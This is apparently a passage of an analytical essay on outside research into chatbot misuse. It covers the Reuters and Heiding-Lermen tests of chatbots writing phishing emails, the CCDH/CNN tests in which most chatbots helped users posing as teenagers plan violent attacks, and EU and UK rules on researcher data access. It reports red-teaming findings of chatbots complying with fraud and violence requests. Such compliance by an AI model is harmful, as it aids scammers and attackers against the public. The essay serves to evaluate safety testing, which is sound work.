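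Reuters says that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the rate. Heiding and Lermen think the rate may instead be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them unusually cautious. Both effects are plausible, and there is no way to tell from the data which was larger.

Heiding and Lermen also describe Meta's models as the most successful, with clicks on 8 of 91 emails, compared with 3 of 83 for Grok. Reuters rightly warns against comparing the chatbots. Each chatbot supplied about two of the nine emails on average, so one tempting offer could account for the whole difference.

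After Reuters told Google that Gemini had helped write phishing emails, Google said it had retrained the chatbot, though it wouldn't describe the changes. The reporters' own tests led to this fix, since none of Gemini's emails were sent to the volunteers. Meta said it kept testing its safeguards, OpenAI declined to comment on the results, and xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. Anthropic replied that using Claude to write phishing scams breaks its usage policy and can lead to suspension, which, read literally, also applies to the Reuters test.

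The study did well on all four requirements for a usable finding. It answered two clear questions, about whether chatbots would write the emails and whether people would click. Reuters didn't need permission to publish, and another team could repeat the study with new volunteers. At least one company acted, though outsiders would have to test Gemini again to confirm that the fix worked.

### Asking the same question through an API

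Reporters who get a chatbot to write a scam can show that it is possible, but not how often it happens. Reuters found that the same request could fail in one chat and succeed minutes later in another. Heiding and Lermen therefore also ran a more systematic test through the companies' APIs. They sent 40 prompts to each of six models, ten in each of four categories, and had another model judge whether each answer contained phishing material.

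Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time in one or more categories. A test this size is cheap, probably a few dollars at commercial prices, so a researcher with no funding could run it. Heiding and Lermen say they plan to release their code and data, which would let others repeat the test exactly.

The percentages are much less precise than they look, since seven successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. One of the four categories also contained requests that gave no sign of criminal intent, so a model could be marked as failing for writing something an honest customer might have wanted. The judge was a Google model, which graded Google's Gemini along with its competitors. The AI Security Institute's fraud tests used different scripts, but their more than 20,000 evaluations give a far better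 estimate of how often models help.

Heiding and Lermen report no change by any company in response to the API test. Perhaps a chart of success rates puts less pressure on a company than a news agency asking why its chatbot wrote a scam. They also tested at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether Google's retraining made Gemini safer.

### Ten chatbots and requests about violence

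An API test also leaves out any protections a company adds to its app. CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested the apps directly in late 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys. They tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios involving violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight would help.

A chatbot counts as "willing" if it helped in more than half of its responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

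The technology site Gizmodo considered the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test supports the broad conclusion that most of these products did not reliably refuse a child who appeared to be planning an attack. It is much weaker evidence for an exact ranking of the products, and it did not measure how many children make such requests.

Gizmodo describes My AI as a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning a product built on another company's model. If that is right, two products based on OpenAI's technology ended up on opposite sides of the 50% line, probably because their instructions, filters or model versions differed. A researcher who tested only the underlying model through an API would have missed this difference and would have had no child's account to test.

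### What researchers lost when social media companies closed their APIs

Social media offers a longer record of what happens when outsiders have routine access to a company's data. With an open research API, a researcher can collect thousands of public posts on a subject, often soon after people write them, without negotiating a new agreement for each question. Another team can run the same search to check the result.

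Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). With the old API, an academic team could probably have collected Grok's posts itself, but in January 2026 even the New York Times relied on an analytics company.

The open APIs covered only what people posted, so they could help a researcher find a scam network's public messages but not the accounts the platform had quietly banned.

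Article 40(12) of the DSA was meant to restore access to public data in the EU. Researchers who have used it have reported shifting application rules, long waits and incomplete data, and some of their clearest findings are about these problems. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised AI images.

A British taskforce spent a year looking for alternatives. Gardener (2026), in *Improving research access to social media data*, summarises its final report, published in September, which recommends three routes:

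- clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public posts
- standard ways for people to donate their own data
- an independent body, set up by law, that would accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data

The taskforce also wants platforms to keep providing APIs, especially for research that needs data in real time. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, argues that scraping, data donation and the independent body solve different problems, and the studies of misuse support this. Scraping works for counting Grok's public images, and donation would let fraud victims hand over their chats with scammers. Only the independent body could reach records that a company keeps private, but it will take the longest to build. Parliament created powers for an access scheme in 2025, but the body's funding, governance and technical design are undecided. The taskforce's work was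 about social media, so fraud researchers can't assume that the body would cover chatbots.

The EU has more experience of how companies respond. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) draws on an 18-month pilot in which researchers worked through the Article 40 procedure with regulators, and on a meeting with major platforms. Several companies were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers supply hypotheses for the platforms to test, which resembles the "independence by permission" of Meta's election studies. Some companies hinted at legal action against researchers.

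Pierri and colleagues also report that researchers often need data before they can win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help it takes to get data. This is testimony from people who want more access, and it does not measure how often the problem stops a project. The problem helps explain why news organisations and campaign groups, which have their own money, produced so many of the best-known results. Pierri and colleagues also urged the EU to bring chatbots under the DSA, which has since happened for ChatGPT.

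### Results by route

| Route | Question answered so far | Time to access | Can others check? | Action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts and APIs | Will chatbots write phishing emails, and do people click? | Immediate for customers; up to about three months for free credits | Yes, until the company changes the model | Google said it retrained Gemini |
| Public posts collected independently | How many of Grok's public images were sexualised? | Days | Yes, while the posts or copies survive | AI Forensics sent cases to regulators and a trusted flagger |
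| Public data under Article 40(12) | How complete is the data that platforms provide? | Often weeks or months | Yes, if the platform approves another team | The Commission fined X, partly over access |
| Companies' own investigations | How did particular groups use ChatGPT or Claude? | Closed to outsiders | In part | Companies banned accounts |
| Outside queries of Anthropic's records | How do people use Claude in general? | About six months from the start of work to the first results | Only from the published outputs | None reported on misuse |
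| Non-public data under Article 40(4) | None yet | Up to 80 working days for a decision, or longer with an extension | Only through a new application | None yet |
| Designated bodies | How often do safeguards fail, and how much abuse imagery is online? | Depends on official approval or a company's agreement | In part | The Internet Watch Foundation got images removed |

Ordinary accounts and public posts have the best record in this table. Studies that use them are quick, others can repeat them, and the company cannot veto publication. But neither source has shown how often people use a chatbot for fraud or how much of that fraud a company stops, and no outsider has yet used a company's records to find out.

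### Why the table is not a fair contest

Even if all the routes worked equally well, the oldest would have produced the most papers. Anyone has been able to test ChatGPT since late 2022, but researchers could not apply for non-public data under Article 40(4) until October 2025, and Anthropic began its pilot in 2026.

Researchers also tend to start with questions they can answer easily. Grok's images were public, and more than half of those in CCDH's sample were sexualised, so 20,000 images were enough. Scams are probably far rarer in chatbot conversations, so a fraud researcher with ChatGPT's records could do much more work than CCDH did and still get a less certain answer.

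Most failed attempts to study misuse leave no public record. An academic whose account a company closes in the first week may have nothing to publish, and a student who expects to lose her account may never start. If 500 people tried to study misuse through ordinary accounts and only ten published something usable, the ten papers would still make the route look productive. Nobody knows how many people have actually tried. The newer routes look worse partly because their attempts are on record, including Anthropic's three teams and the 49 applications that coordinators had counted under Article 40(4) by May.

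Some successes also go unpublished, because a tester in a bug bounty programme may get a serious weakness fixed but never be allowed to write about it. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much each route has improved public safety.

The routes also differ in who uses them. Some of the apparent advantage of uninvited testing may come from Reuters being a large news agency. It has experienced reporters, and companies know that its questions may lead to bad publicity. A doctoral student who sent Google the same results might not have got a reply. Reuters, however, would probably not qualify for access under Article 40(4), since it is not a research organisation.

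### No approvals yet under Article 40(4)

As of mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after the procedure opened, coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data. This is a poor start, but it does not yet show that the law's design fails.

How strongly the lack of approvals counts against the design depends on how many applications have been decided, which is fewer than the number submitted if some are still waiting. If the procedure will eventually approve one application in five and coordinators had decided ten by September, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten were refusals, so the result could be bad luck. If they had decided 49, the chance that all were refusals would be about one in 56,000, and the result would be strong evidence against the design.

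Pierri and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the first decisions would also be slow, because researchers care about methods and openness while regulators and university data officers worry about legal liability, and each group has to learn what the other wants. They expected the first decisions in late February 2026, and the Dutch universities were refused that month, largely for reasons that a better-prepared team could fix. Because the first applicants misunderstood the paperwork, their results are weak evidence of how a second round will do.

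No one has been able to use the procedure on a chatbot company's main product, because OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT have not yet begun. If OpenAI later refused to hand over conversations, that would be much better evidence about misuse research than a delay over TikTok's political videos.

The time limits are part of the design, so these excuses don't apply to them. If a researcher had applied for X's records on Grok on 2 January 2026, the regulator would have had until late April to decide, more than three months after X restricted the image tool. She could not have warned anyone in time, but she might still have learned how many requests X had blocked and how many it had let through before the restrictions, if X had kept the records.
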